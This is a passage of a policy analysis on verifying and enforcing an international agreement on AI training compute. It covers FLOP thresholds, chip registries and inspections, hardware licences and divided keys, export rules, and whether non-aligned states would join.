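Any fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as training methods become more efficient. A body that wants to restrict a given capability has to lower the threshold as methods improve, while one that wants to supervise only the leading developers has to raise it as their training runs grow. *Beyond the Threshold*, a forum post, suggests setting the threshold two orders of magnitude from the most capable publicly known model. If this means a hundredth of that model's training compute, a leading run of 10²⁷ FLOP would put the threshold at 10²⁵, and a later run of 10²⁸ would move it to 10²⁶. Legislators would not have to amend the law for each change, but after the second run anyone could train models with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP without the supervision previously required.

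The total also depends on how the rule treats reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP on pre-training, 5 × 10²⁵ on the model's attempts at tasks and 10²⁵ on adjusting the weights. The total is 1.2 × 10²⁶ if the attempts count and 7 × 10²⁵ if they don't. California's law counts reinforcement learning, but a treaty would need to state that this includes the attempts. Compute used after release is harder to include. Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that risk also comes from the compute used to run a model and from "scaffolding", the software that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. Both can improve a model without adding to its training total.

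Training that builds on an existing model is the most awkward case. Suppose a hospital takes a free model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and adapts it to medical records with another 10²¹. If the body adds the two figures, the hospital's work counts as a frontier training run. If it counts only new compute, a large developer could add almost 10²⁶ FLOP to the same model without permission. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Here, that would be about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the rule would cover the developer but not the hospital. A joint body could adopt the same fraction, as long as it added up successive modifications.

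Counts of training compute do not cover distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's answers. The small model may gain much of the larger one's ability using a fraction of the compute.

### A thousand chips for a year

Suppose each registered user may hold 1,000 H100-class chips without asking permission, a number that also appears as a limit in an American draft rule. At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second each, the chips perform this much computing in a year:

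1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A user with this much compute would need about eight years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, by which time the model would be long out of date. A body that adopts the 10²⁶ threshold could therefore let such a user work without much supervision. The same user would reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in under ten months.

A B300 performs about 9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second at the same 40% utilisation. A thousand of them would perform 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year and reach 10²⁶ in about three and a half years. Using 8-bit numbers could roughly halve that time. The computing speed allowed by a limit of 1,000 chips therefore more than doubled in two chip generations, without anyone voting to change the limit. The body should set the limit in FLOP per second instead. A limit equal to the speed of 1,000 H100s would then allow only about 440 B300s.

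Pooling chips changes the result much more. If their chips worked together efficiently, eight users with 1,000 H100s each could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, and fifteen users with 1,000 B300s each could do it in under 90 days. Each user would still be within its own limit. Users could also pool for innocent reasons, such as fifteen Latin American universities wanting to train a good model in Spanish and Portuguese that none could afford alone.

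The multinational body would have to count compute by model as well as by user, adding up everything used to train one set of weights, whoever owned the chips. Universities training a model together could then apply jointly for a supervised run. A scheme without this procedure would penalize the cooperation that smaller states need to catch up. But to count by model, inspectors must know which jobs belong together, which they can't learn from a list of chip owners.

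### Checking from the factory to the data centre

*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, defines verification broadly as one party's ability to attest to another's actions. For compute, this would start with a chip registry like the one Belfield proposes. The registry would record each chip's serial number, type and first buyer, which would tell the body how much computing power each country and company should have, but not what the chips were doing. Because the entries could still reveal a company's expansion plans or an army's purchases, members might see only national totals while a small staff saw the rest. Advanced Nvidia chips already carry individual identities and secret keys, so creating a registry would be mainly administrative work. Nobody runs an international registry yet, and the millions of chips already sold, including smuggled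 ones, would be hard to add.

A chain of custody would keep the registry accurate. Seller and buyer would each report every transfer, and inspectors would visit a random sample of chips to check that they were where the records put them. If 100 of a data centre's 2,000 registered chips are missing, checking about 60 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If only ten are missing, inspectors have to check roughly 500. The method is good at detecting large diversions, which matter most for frontier training. Inspectors would see the layout of the building but not the customers' data. Accountants and nuclear inspectors have long used such sampling, but nobody has tried it on AI chips under an international agreement.

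Location checks can replace some of the visits. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its secret key and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply after six milliseconds proves that the key is within 900 kilometres of the server, and probably within 600, because light is slower in optical fibre. A slow reply is inconclusive, since the network may be busy. The check can show that a chip registered in São Paulo isn't in Shanghai, but it can't distinguish Singapore from Johor, just across the strait in Malaysia, or reveal what the chip is computing.

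Location verification is one of the more mature detection tools. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that estimates a chip's location from the communication delay between the chip and Nvidia's servers, and had demonstrated it privately. Under a multinational scheme, someone other than an American company would have to run some of those servers.

Limits on linking chips would instead make large training runs impractical. In a design that researchers at RAND described in 2024, each chip can exchange data at full speed only with a fixed group of others. A group of 64 H100s could run a copy of a frontier model or train a modest model. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take the group about 15 months, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take over 120 years. Inspectors would check the design and a sample of chips, and wouldn't have to see any of the owner's work.

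The nearest thing to a test of preventing training by slowing the links between chips is discouraging. To comply with American export rules, Nvidia sold Chinese customers the H800, a version of the H100 with links less than half as fast. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model, which performed close to the best models of its time. The H800's links were still very fast, so a limit meant to prevent training would have to be far stricter, and no commercial AI chip has such a limit.

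More than two dozen researchers took this idea further in October 2026 by proposing a "hardwired pause". It would stop production of training-capable chips for perhaps ten years and replace them with inference-only chips, which lack some of the operations needed for training. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* reports that the chips could also be limited to approved models. Members of the group say in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that chips built around one model already exist, but are commercially unattractive while frontier models keep changing. They also suggest internationally governed "scientific preserves" for training-capable chips.

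This two-tier arrangement builds the line into the hardware, which would make inspections much simpler. But the line would be in a bad place for many non-aligned states. A university training a small model in its own language would need the restricted kind of chip and might have to ask for time in a preserve. If chips ran only approved models, whoever approved them would also control everyday use.

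### What the chips are doing

The data centre's operator would submit usage reports stating how many chips worked together on each job and for how long, with a code in place of the customer's name. A job with 320 H100s for 90 days would appear as about 690,000 chip-hours, which an inspector can convert into at most 10²⁴ FLOP at the usual utilisation. The customer's data and software would stay private. The body would also need a code for the model each job was training, to recognise pooled jobs.

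Reporting chip use would need little new technology, because cloud companies already record chip-hours for billing. The difficulty is verifying the reports. Belfield describes one partial check, in which an auditor sends a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips and sees whether they respond in time. A late response suggests that the chip is busy. The auditor can compare the results with the reported activity, but learns nothing about the content of the work, including whether a busy chip is training a model or running one.

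Governments are already moving towards limits that depend on such records. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that chips rented abroad supply two-fifths of China's AI compute, and reports that the American export rule of November 2026 caps how much Chinese firms may rent. It warns that the firms could rent in Northern Virginia instead, because the rule does not cover data centres inside the United States. A joint body would have to require the same reports from data centres in supplier states.

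Remote confirmation of workloads would show what a busy chip is doing. In a scheme Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023, chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights they are working on, and the developer keeps a full record of the training run. Inspectors pick a few short segments, repeat the calculation and check whether the result matches the fingerprints. Repeating a thousandth of a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 320 H100s about nine days. If those chips were in a sealed room at the developer's site, the weights would stay on site and inspectors could receive only a pass or fail result.

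Checking what a developer has trained is the least mature step and also the most useful. Nvidia's recent chips can already produce a signed report of their settings and basic software, which cloud customers use to check that nobody has tampered with a machine, but the report doesn't identify the model being trained. Researchers have tested ways of checking training records on small language models, but repeating a calculation on different chips can give slightly different results. A developer could also keep some chips out of the scheme, and only the registry and visits could find those.

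Site inspection is the last step and a check on the others. Inspectors would count chips, trace the cables between them, look for tampering and compare what they found with the usage reports. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* also proposes letting inspectors work alongside the staff and question them. It argues that this would make an unapproved training run extremely difficult to hide. That is plausible inside a declared data centre, where a frontier run occupies a large part of the building for months. Nuclear and chemical inspectors have well-tested procedures for such visits, but no international body has the right to inspect AI data centres.

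### The inspector's questions and the host's secrets

Governments have good reasons to refuse monitoring. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) quote the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that the openness that proves a state's compliance may also reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit. An AI data centre contains secrets unrelated to compliance, including training methods, customers' files, the building's security and model weights, a copy of which could be worth more than anything an inspector could steal from a uranium plant.

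The fear that inspectors will spy has a precedent. In 1999 American officials acknowledged that US intelligence had used the United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for its own eavesdropping. Non-aligned states will remember this when a supplier state offers to provide the inspectors and their equipment.

From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed instruments that would measure a secret nuclear weapon component and show only a green or a red light. The sealed room for repeating training segments follows the same principle. But both sides have to trust the equipment. The host worries that it transmits secrets, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged it to show green. They could build it together from randomly chosen parts, but a country with few chip engineers would find it difficult to judge the result. A non-aligned member could ask for the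 right to hire its own experts, paid from the common budget.

The access inspectors need would depend on the size of the facility. Counting chips and measuring electricity use requires very little secret information and may be enough to show that a building is too small for a frontier run. A hospital with 300 chips could be cleared this way. Only operators with tens of thousands of linked chips would have to accept workload checks, and most of those operators are in the United States and China. The most intrusive inspections would therefore fall where the risk is, reversing the nuclear pattern, in which states without weapons accepted the strictest inspections.

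Military data centres would be the exception. Exempting them from an agreement would leave the largest military powers with clusters that nobody checks, while including them would require those powers to admit foreigners to some of their most secret buildings. None of the seven checks resolves this, though inspectors could at least count the chips delivered to military sites and keep the total below the number needed for a frontier run.

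### How ready the tools are

In Shapira's interview *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris, who advises the American government on AI risk, says the technology to verify a Chinese halt with confidence does not exist today. Recommendations from IFP, a Washington think tank, also suggest that verification tools are unfinished. IFP wants prizes for developing them, government research programmes, hardware for testing them and a "fully verifiable data center".

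Advocates of the hardwired pause are more confident, largely because they expect less of detection. They accept that nobody may ever detect one person training a small model on one computer. But they argue that a run well beyond today's frontier would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and that the owner would have to convince other countries that the chips were being used for something else. Both views can be right, because today's methods could probably detect a very large run in a country that admits inspectors, but they can't rule out a run just above 10²⁶ FLOP somewhere in the world, especially since such a run needs only about 14,000 B300s for 90 days.

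How much certainty a government needs is partly a political choice. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) draws on nuclear verification to warn against planning for the worst case. He proposes an exchange between verification experts. He considers definitions and mechanics tedious but critical, and wants the technical work to start even if a deal seems unlikely. The argument for starting early is strong, because engineers would need years to design, build and distribute chips with new checks.

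Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, published by Just Security on 18 November, argue that rules can constrain the whole process of developing and deploying frontier AI in ways that others can verify, report and independently audit. Supervising the process could cover things that a FLOP count misses, including distillation, heavy use of compute after training, and pre-release tests. It would also shift auditors' attention from the data centre to the developer's records and meetings, which contain more of its secrets. The auditors' independence would be the hardest part for a multinational body to negotiate. Brazil or India, for example, would want auditors who are independent of the US government as well as of OpenAI, which auditors licensed by the US might not be.

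## What happens when a host or member breaks the agreement

Inspectors and auditors can report a breach, but someone else has to stop it. A host state might seize the joint facility, a user might train a larger model than it is permitted to, a member might leave, or a supplier might refuse a user who qualifies. The proposals discuss breaches by hosts and users at length but barely discuss breaches by suppliers.

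### A host seizes the facility

The IAEA expert group of 2005 described how a host could seize the plant. It might create a political emergency, expel the foreign staff, withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (which would end its safeguards agreement) and run the plant without international control. The partners would know almost immediately because their employees would have been sent home. The group expected a seizure to alienate the partners, perhaps provoke retaliation, and warn other governments, "hopefully within the 3 months necessary to do something about it".

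A seized data centre would leave less time. A cluster of 100,000 H100-class chips, each running at 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, would complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days, and 100,000 B300s would take about 13 days. The host would also need time to replace the departed engineers and post-train the model, but it could prepare its data and software before the seizure.

A host that seized the facility might not need to train a model, because it would immediately have the weights of any finished model stored there. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests encrypting weights so that only particular chips can read them. But the host would have those chips too, so encryption would help only if the partners could also stop them from running.

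The partners would lose capacity worth nearly $3 billion a year, at a rental price of $3.39 an hour per chip. Users in other countries would lose any computing jobs they were running there. If the host trained a dangerous model, the harm could extend to countries outside the project.

The IAEA group wanted responses ready at four levels: the partners in the facility, the IAEA, the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the UN Security Council. It also wanted the founding agreement to define a violation, name who would judge it, and list measures the partners could take themselves. In a compute agreement, the partners could withdraw engineers and software support, and the joint agency could revoke the host's certificate. The member states could then stop chip exports, and the Security Council could impose sanctions. Only the partners are likely to act within 29 days. The Council might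 never act if the host was a permanent member, such as the United States in Belfield's allied partnership.

### How the design changes what a host gains

If France had seized Eurodif, it would have gained only its partners' share of the uranium, because it already owned the enrichment technology and ran the plant. Similarly, an American host that seized a joint data centre would gain more chips but no new kind of capability, because it could already train frontier models, whereas a Brazilian host would gain a capability that Brazil did not have before. Supplier states can therefore argue that they are the safest hosts, although hosting the data centre there would leave every other partner dependent on them.

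Urenco's members divided the work of designing and making centrifuges. The IAEA group thought this, together with close oversight, could make a unilateral breakout extremely difficult. But a member that left could still run its existing plant, and dividing the supply of replacement chips would have the same weakness. To stop a training run within a month, the partners need to control something the data centre uses every few days.

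### Cutting off new chips

Belfield expects members' need for new chips to deter them from breaking the agreement, because older generations go out of date within years or even months. He is probably right over a period of a few years. Frontier training compute has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. If a seized data centre could complete a frontier run in 90 days at first, and that trend continued, it would need 360 days to complete a new frontier run a year later and about four years the year after that. A government that wanted to remain competitive would therefore lose a lot by seizing it.

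But Belfield's argument doesn't apply to a training run that finishes in a month, because the host would have its model before it missed a generation of chips. Better training methods would also make it easier for the host to build whatever the agreement was meant to restrict, even as it fell further behind the leaders.

The threat also applies mainly to importers. Brazil could lose its supply of advanced chips, but no other member could easily cut off the United States, which designs most of them.

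### Licences that expire

Remote enforcement could take effect within days if a chip's licence had to be renewed often. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences that each unlock a set amount of computing. Once that amount is used up, the chip shuts down or slows until its operator gets another licence.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, into each chip, each controlling a piece of logic that the chip needs. A block generates a random number and sends it to the authority that issues licences, which signs the number with a secret key. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance, then subtracts one for each operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops the logic it controls. A host can't reuse an old licence, because every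 request contains a new random number. It also can't keep the chips running by disconnecting the building, because without new licences they stop when their allowance runs out.

The size of each licence determines how much a host could do after a seizure. The 100,000 chips perform about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day, so three days' allowance would be enough for about a tenth of a 10²⁶ FLOP run, and a month's allowance would be enough to finish it. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, which leaves honest users time to restore a broken connection. In another design, chips slow to 1% of their normal speed when their licence expires, so the same run would take almost eight years.

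To use a chip without a licence, the host would have to disable most of its blocks without damaging the logic beside them. For 100,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each, that means disabling more than 500 million blocks. Using a stolen key would be much easier, so Petrie recommends different keys for different batches. But he designed the system mainly to resist a private group with about a billion dollars. He treats a state with physical access to the chips as the harder case, and a host that seized a data centre would be such a state.

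These chips do not exist yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, from April 2026, rates both off-switches and expiring licences as still needing research and development. It cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment. On that estimate, an agreement signed today could not rely on these chips for at least five years. Petrie thinks firmware using the security features of existing chips could provide an off-switch sooner, but a skilled attacker could defeat it more easily.

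### Dividing the keys

Whoever issues the licences can refuse them for political reasons. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes letting a central authority, perhaps an international one, approve or deny renewals on grounds that include "current risk levels" as well as a user's compliance. A user who had broken no rule could therefore lose its compute because officials had become more worried about risk.

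Several states could hold the keys jointly. Suppose there are five keyholders, none of them the host. If a licence needs all five signatures, any one keyholder can shut the facility down by refusing to sign. If it needs three, a shutdown takes three refusals, and if it needs two, a shutdown takes four. The two-signature rule best protects a non-aligned user from a political shutdown, but it also lets a host that has seized the facility keep running it with the help of two allied keyholders. Requiring three of the five signatures seems a reasonable compromise, provided no bloc holds three keys.

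Divided keys are less mature than expiring licences. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates them as speculative because nobody has built a prototype or settled what should happen when a keyholder fails to answer.

The keyholders would also have to trust the chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that a bloc that designed the licensing hardware for a rival's chips could hide flaws in it and use them to restrict those chips. They suggest fitting each device with two security processors, one from each bloc, and locking it if their outputs differ. Countries outside both blocs could then trust the device as long as they trusted the blocs not to collude. This would prevent either bloc from secretly unlocking a chip, but either could presumably still lock a non-aligned state's chips by making its own processor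 give a different output.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes protections against political misuse. Several parties would have to authorise any shutdown, auditors could inspect tamper-evident records, and the rules would lapse unless members renewed them. Civil society groups would have seats on the oversight bodies. These measures would make abuse harder to carry out and to hide, but they would not restart chips that had already been shut down. The paper also cites a warning from Heim that even a state's allies might avoid chips that the state could turn off remotely.

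American legislation is moving towards control by a single government. In March 2026 a House committee approved the Chip Security Act 42–0. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), that version required chip companies to verify that their products were not reaching China and report to the Commerce Department, but did not require location tracking or remote shutdown. By December, Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) described the bills before Congress as requiring location trackers on some chips. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that congressional leaders have since agreed to attach the act and two related bills to the annual defence bill, but Congress has not yet passed it. If trackers become compulsory, other countries will have reason to ask whether the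 United States will require remote shutdown next.

### Several hosts

Partners could also limit what a host gains from a seizure by spreading the chips over several countries. If five countries each held 20,000 chips, a host that seized its share would need about 145 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Spreading the same chips over ten countries would raise that to about 290 days. The partners could build these data centres today, without having to trust a secret key.

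Using the sites together for a legitimate frontier run would be difficult. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, companies have so far trained models of up to about 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Beam has about 50 times as many parameters. Dedicated links between a few large sites would work better, but any host could then interrupt the joint run by disconnecting its own site.

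| Remedy | Effect on a seized facility | Maturity | Who could misuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing cloud accounts | None, once the host controls the operator | Available now | The operator and its government |
| Expiring licences | Chips stop or slow within days | Needs research and development | Whoever signs the licences |
| Divided keys | The same, if enough keyholders refuse | Speculative; no prototype | Enough keyholders to block renewal |
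| Several hosts | A run takes months longer | Sites can be built now; joint frontier training is unproven | Each host, over its own share |

For the next few years, spreading the chips is therefore the only one of these remedies the partners could rely on against a host. It would delay a training run long enough for them to respond, but they would still need a way to stop it.

### A user trains above the permitted line

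A company that trains a larger model than the agreement allows could harm anyone exposed to that model. If the agreement punishes the whole state, the violation could also harm other compute users in that country. If the company rents its compute, the data centre operator could notice the job growing and close the account within hours, but could not stop the company from moving to another provider. A company that owns its chips might go unnoticed until its next report or inspection.

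The operator's nationality also matters. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Yi, Nie and colleagues (2025) reviewed 775 data centres outside the United States and estimated how often foreign authorities could have legal power over them through their operators. They conclude that American operators give the US government a way to regulate chips already in other countries, and that a local data centre doesn't guarantee local control. An American company running a data centre in São Paulo could stop a training run there on the US government's orders, whether or not the run was authorised.

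*The Open-Weight Paradox* sets out an escalation ladder for breaches:

1. Unusual computing patterns, credible outside reports, missing records or a run above the agreed threshold lead to extra scrutiny.
2. An initial breach leads to compulsory correction and closer monitoring.
3. A continuing breach leads to suspension of the user's certificate, which restricts its connections to the governed infrastructure.
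4. A serious or repeated breach goes to a multilateral enforcement body. Member states may then respond together with export controls and loss of access to pooled compute.

The ladder suits a university that submits inaccurate records, but it is too slow for a company with 32,000 H100-class chips, which could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days while officials were still asking for corrections. The body should be able to suspend a run that large immediately and hear the appeal afterwards, while leaving the user's other work alone. If the body was wrong, the user could resume from a saved copy of the weights and would have lost only time.

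The export penalties also depend on individual states. The paper points out that the IAEA cannot impose export controls, and that a compute body would likewise need its members to impose them. The United States could refuse to punish a close ally, or could punish a user the body had cleared.

### A member withdraws

A member that leaves after giving proper notice may not have broken the agreement, but the remaining members would still lose its money, its chips and its promise of restraint. They would learn that it was leaving when it gave notice, but it could have spent years preparing.

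The IAEA group suggested that states taking part in a joint plant could give up their right to withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Alternatively, they could agree that safeguards would continue after they withdrew, or promise to return equipment and materials. The group also considered two less dramatic cases, in which a state might take over the joint plant without leaving the treaty, or a non-host partner might misuse its engineers' knowledge from the plant to build something at home.

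A departing member could return chips but not the knowledge it had gained, and nobody could be sure that it had deleted every copy of a model's weights. A long notice period would help only if inspectors stayed until the end, because a member with 100,000 H100-class chips could otherwise perform 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP of uninspected training in a year.

The right to leave also protects non-aligned states. If the larger members lowered the compute threshold until it covered ordinary university work, threatening to withdraw might be a non-aligned state's best way to object. A fair compromise would let members leave, but any chips they had received under the agreement would remain subject to inspection.

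### A supplier refuses a user who qualifies

When a supplier breaks its promise, the user suffers first and knows within hours. The user can complain to the joint body, but the body has little to withhold from a state that makes or controls the chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* warns about politically motivated denials of compute, but its ladder of penalties includes none for a supplier that denies compute this way. India's experience at Tarapur and the American suspension of June 2026 suggest that a supplier can stop deliveries and face little more than criticism.

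It may sometimes be unclear who broke the promise. Eastland reports that Nvidia said in November it had stopped selling the H200 to China, although it had licences, which allow sales but do not require them. The IAEA group doubted how far customers could rely on assurances from private companies, and noted that a government's backing would cover only suppliers under its own jurisdiction. Congress could also obstruct chip exports, since pending American bills would give it more oversight of them. A guarantee therefore needs separate promises from the company and its government.

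One possible penalty is a bond that the supplier deposits in advance and loses if it refuses a qualified user. A $300 million bond could pay for 125 replacement runs of 10²⁴ FLOP at about $2.4 million each. If the cut-off tripled rental prices, the same runs would require a $900 million bond. A bank outside the supplier's territory should hold the money so that the supplier can't freeze it. The bank should pay as soon as the user meets the factual test for a failure of supply. The supplier's government should provide at least part of the deposit, because a company that refuses a user may be obeying a government order.

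A bond would compensate users better than it would deter governments. A government that believed a user was helping a hostile army would forfeit $300 million with little hesitation. Even with the money, the user might find no chips to rent during a shortage, much as Iran got its Eurodif loan back but no uranium.

A reserve outside the supplier's territory would provide actual computing, but not if the supplier could let the chips' licences expire. The expiring licences that protect partners from a host could therefore also defeat the guarantee. The body could use chips without them for a small reserve of 10,000 H100-class chips. A host that seized all of them would need about 290 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, and if five hosts held 2,000 each, any one of them would need about four years. The chips would still age and the supplier could refuse to replace them, but users would have a few years to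 find another source instead of a few hours.

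## Whether non-aligned states would join

A bond and a small reserve may not be enough to attract members. A non-aligned state would compare the guarantee with the compute it can get without joining. That supply currently depends mostly on the United States, which has repeatedly changed its rules on chip exports since January 2025.

### The American tiers

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describes the rule's purpose as keeping advanced AI away from malicious users while giving access to countries and companies that accepted security conditions. The rule offered roughly the same bargain as a two-tier arrangement, except that one government wrote all the terms.

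The rule put countries into three groups. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* counts 18 in "Tier 1", mostly close American allies such as Britain, Germany and Japan, which could import with few restrictions. The bottom group was China, Russia and about twenty other countries under American arms embargoes. Everyone else was in the middle, including India, Brazil, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and even Israel.

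A country in the middle group could normally import about 50,000 H100-class chips over three years, or 100,000 if its government signed an agreement on security and export controls. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips a year per buyer did not count towards the cap. Nor did chips in data centres built there by approved cloud companies from the United States and its close allies, but each company could place no more than 7% of its AI computing power in any one middle-group country. A cluster of 50,000 H100s could complete a training run of about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. A middle-group country could therefore have run one large national project, but only by using its whole allocation.

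The Trump administration announced in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, that it would drop the Diffusion Rule. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reports that the Commerce Department thought the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged diplomatic relations. But the department only promised not to enforce it. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, decided that this promise was itself a regulation that the department should have sent to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) concluded that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. The department did not formally repeal it until November 2026, so for eighteen months officials did not apply the rule as written.

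In March 2026 reporters obtained a draft of a replacement. It set conditions by the number of chips, and The Indian Express' *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports* carries Reuters' account of them:

| Size of installation | What the draft would have demanded |
|---|---|
| Under 1,000 chips | Possibly a licence, unless the seller monitored the chips and the buyer used software that prevented linking them into a larger cluster |
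| Up to 100,000 | Assurances from the buyer's government to the American government |
| Up to 200,000 | Possibly visits by American export officials as well |
| 200,000 or more | Security guarantees or investment in American AI data centres |

Bloomberg's account, relayed in Tom's Hardware's *US gov't preps sweeping export controls for Nvidia, AMD AI hardware*, differs slightly. In it, the chips are counted as GB300s, the last step applies to a single company's chips in one country, and the buyer's side provides both the guarantees and the investment. At the usual 40% utilisation, 200,000 GB300s could complete a training run of about 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days.

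The draft treated foreign customers more equally than the Diffusion Rule had, because close allies would have lost their exemption. But American companies building at home would not have needed permission, and investing in an American data centre does not show that a foreign one is safe. Saif Khan, who worked on national security in the Biden administration, thought the rule could reduce smuggling but feared that officials would use the broad licensing to bargain with allies.

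The Commerce Department withdrew the draft on 13 March, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026), and the rule that the department issued in November does not contain the draft's four steps. The demand for investment may return in individual deals, however. The department said in March that it wanted to formalise the approach it had taken with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which both agreed to invest in the United States.

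### The November rule

The November rule abolished the three tiers but raised the number of countries that need a licence for advanced chips from about 40 to about 45, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The additions are Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, which the department considers more likely than most to let chips leak to China. Officials will decide each application separately. They will consider the effect on American national security and foreign policy, the quality of the country's own export controls, and its cooperation with American enforcement, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). An access guarantee would have to rule out refusals on foreign policy grounds.

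The rule also lets an American cloud company bring chips into São Paulo without a licence if the seller sends monthly reports, while a Brazilian competitor there has to apply for one and wait. Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA* (2026) reports that Brazil's software industry association called this unequal competition and that the government set up a task force to measure the effects. The United Arab Emirates got better terms. Most shipments there need a licence, but officials start from a presumption of approval, and some approved companies need none.

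The new controls affected deliveries within days. Nvidia told its partners to suspend server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia while it worked out how to comply, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Exame's *Nvidia suspende envio de servidores de IA a 4 países* (2026). The same article reports that Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, cancelled a $150 million contract for computing time in Indonesia. A data centre now needs a licence to give Chinese companies access to more computing power than about 750 H100s provide, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That many chips could perform about 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. Indonesia can therefore lose Chinese customers because of an American rule, even if no Indonesian has smuggled anything.

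### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organisation

Both leading AI powers now have a group of partner countries. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals to software. KBS World's *Pax Silica* reports that the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates attended the first summit but did not sign its declaration. The Emirates, India and Qatar have since joined.

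On 15 November 2026 these three countries signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Anews reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to follow. The signatories agree on which technologies and infrastructure they need to protect, from chip designs to ports, and call this a shared task. They also plan working groups on five subjects, including supply chains and the adoption of AI. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the full text. The preamble recognises the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies", but the declaration does not commit members to supplying chips, set a price or give a member any remedy if another member cuts it off.

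The declaration guarantees little. The next day, the Commerce Department put Singapore, a founding member of Pax Silica, on the list of countries with a high risk of diversion. IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation* reports that Singapore has asked American officials how the rule will work and wants legitimate companies to keep their access. The problem is narrower for Israel, another founder, whose chip designers cannot qualify as "authorized" under the November rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) therefore predicts immediate disruption for designers without separate approval.

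China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organisation in 2025, but no country had announced that it would join until 29 signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries (Reuters, *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*). The Shanghai-based organisation is supposed to promote cooperation and make AI beneficial, safe and fair. Its members commit to consultation, joint contribution and shared benefit (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026), but neither these commitments nor the organisation's aims amount to a promise of computing power.

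| | Pax Silica | World AI Cooperation Organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Began | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Led by | United States | China |
| Non-aligned or hedging members | India, Qatar, Singapore, United Arab Emirates, Kazakhstan | Brazil, Indonesia, Ethiopia, Kazakhstan |
| What members undertake | To protect technology and infrastructure, and cooperate on enforcement | To consult and cooperate on AI governance |
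| Compute that the founding texts guarantee | None | None known |
| What the leading power offers separately | Export deals for advanced American chips | Open models, grants and loans |

The separate offers matter more than the founding texts. China has given grants or loans for projects involving AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries, according to the research group AidData, as reported in Business Standard. Nigeria, Zambia, Ghana, Bangladesh and Kenya are among the main recipients. China can offer money and free models more easily than chips, because Huawei cannot yet meet demand in China.

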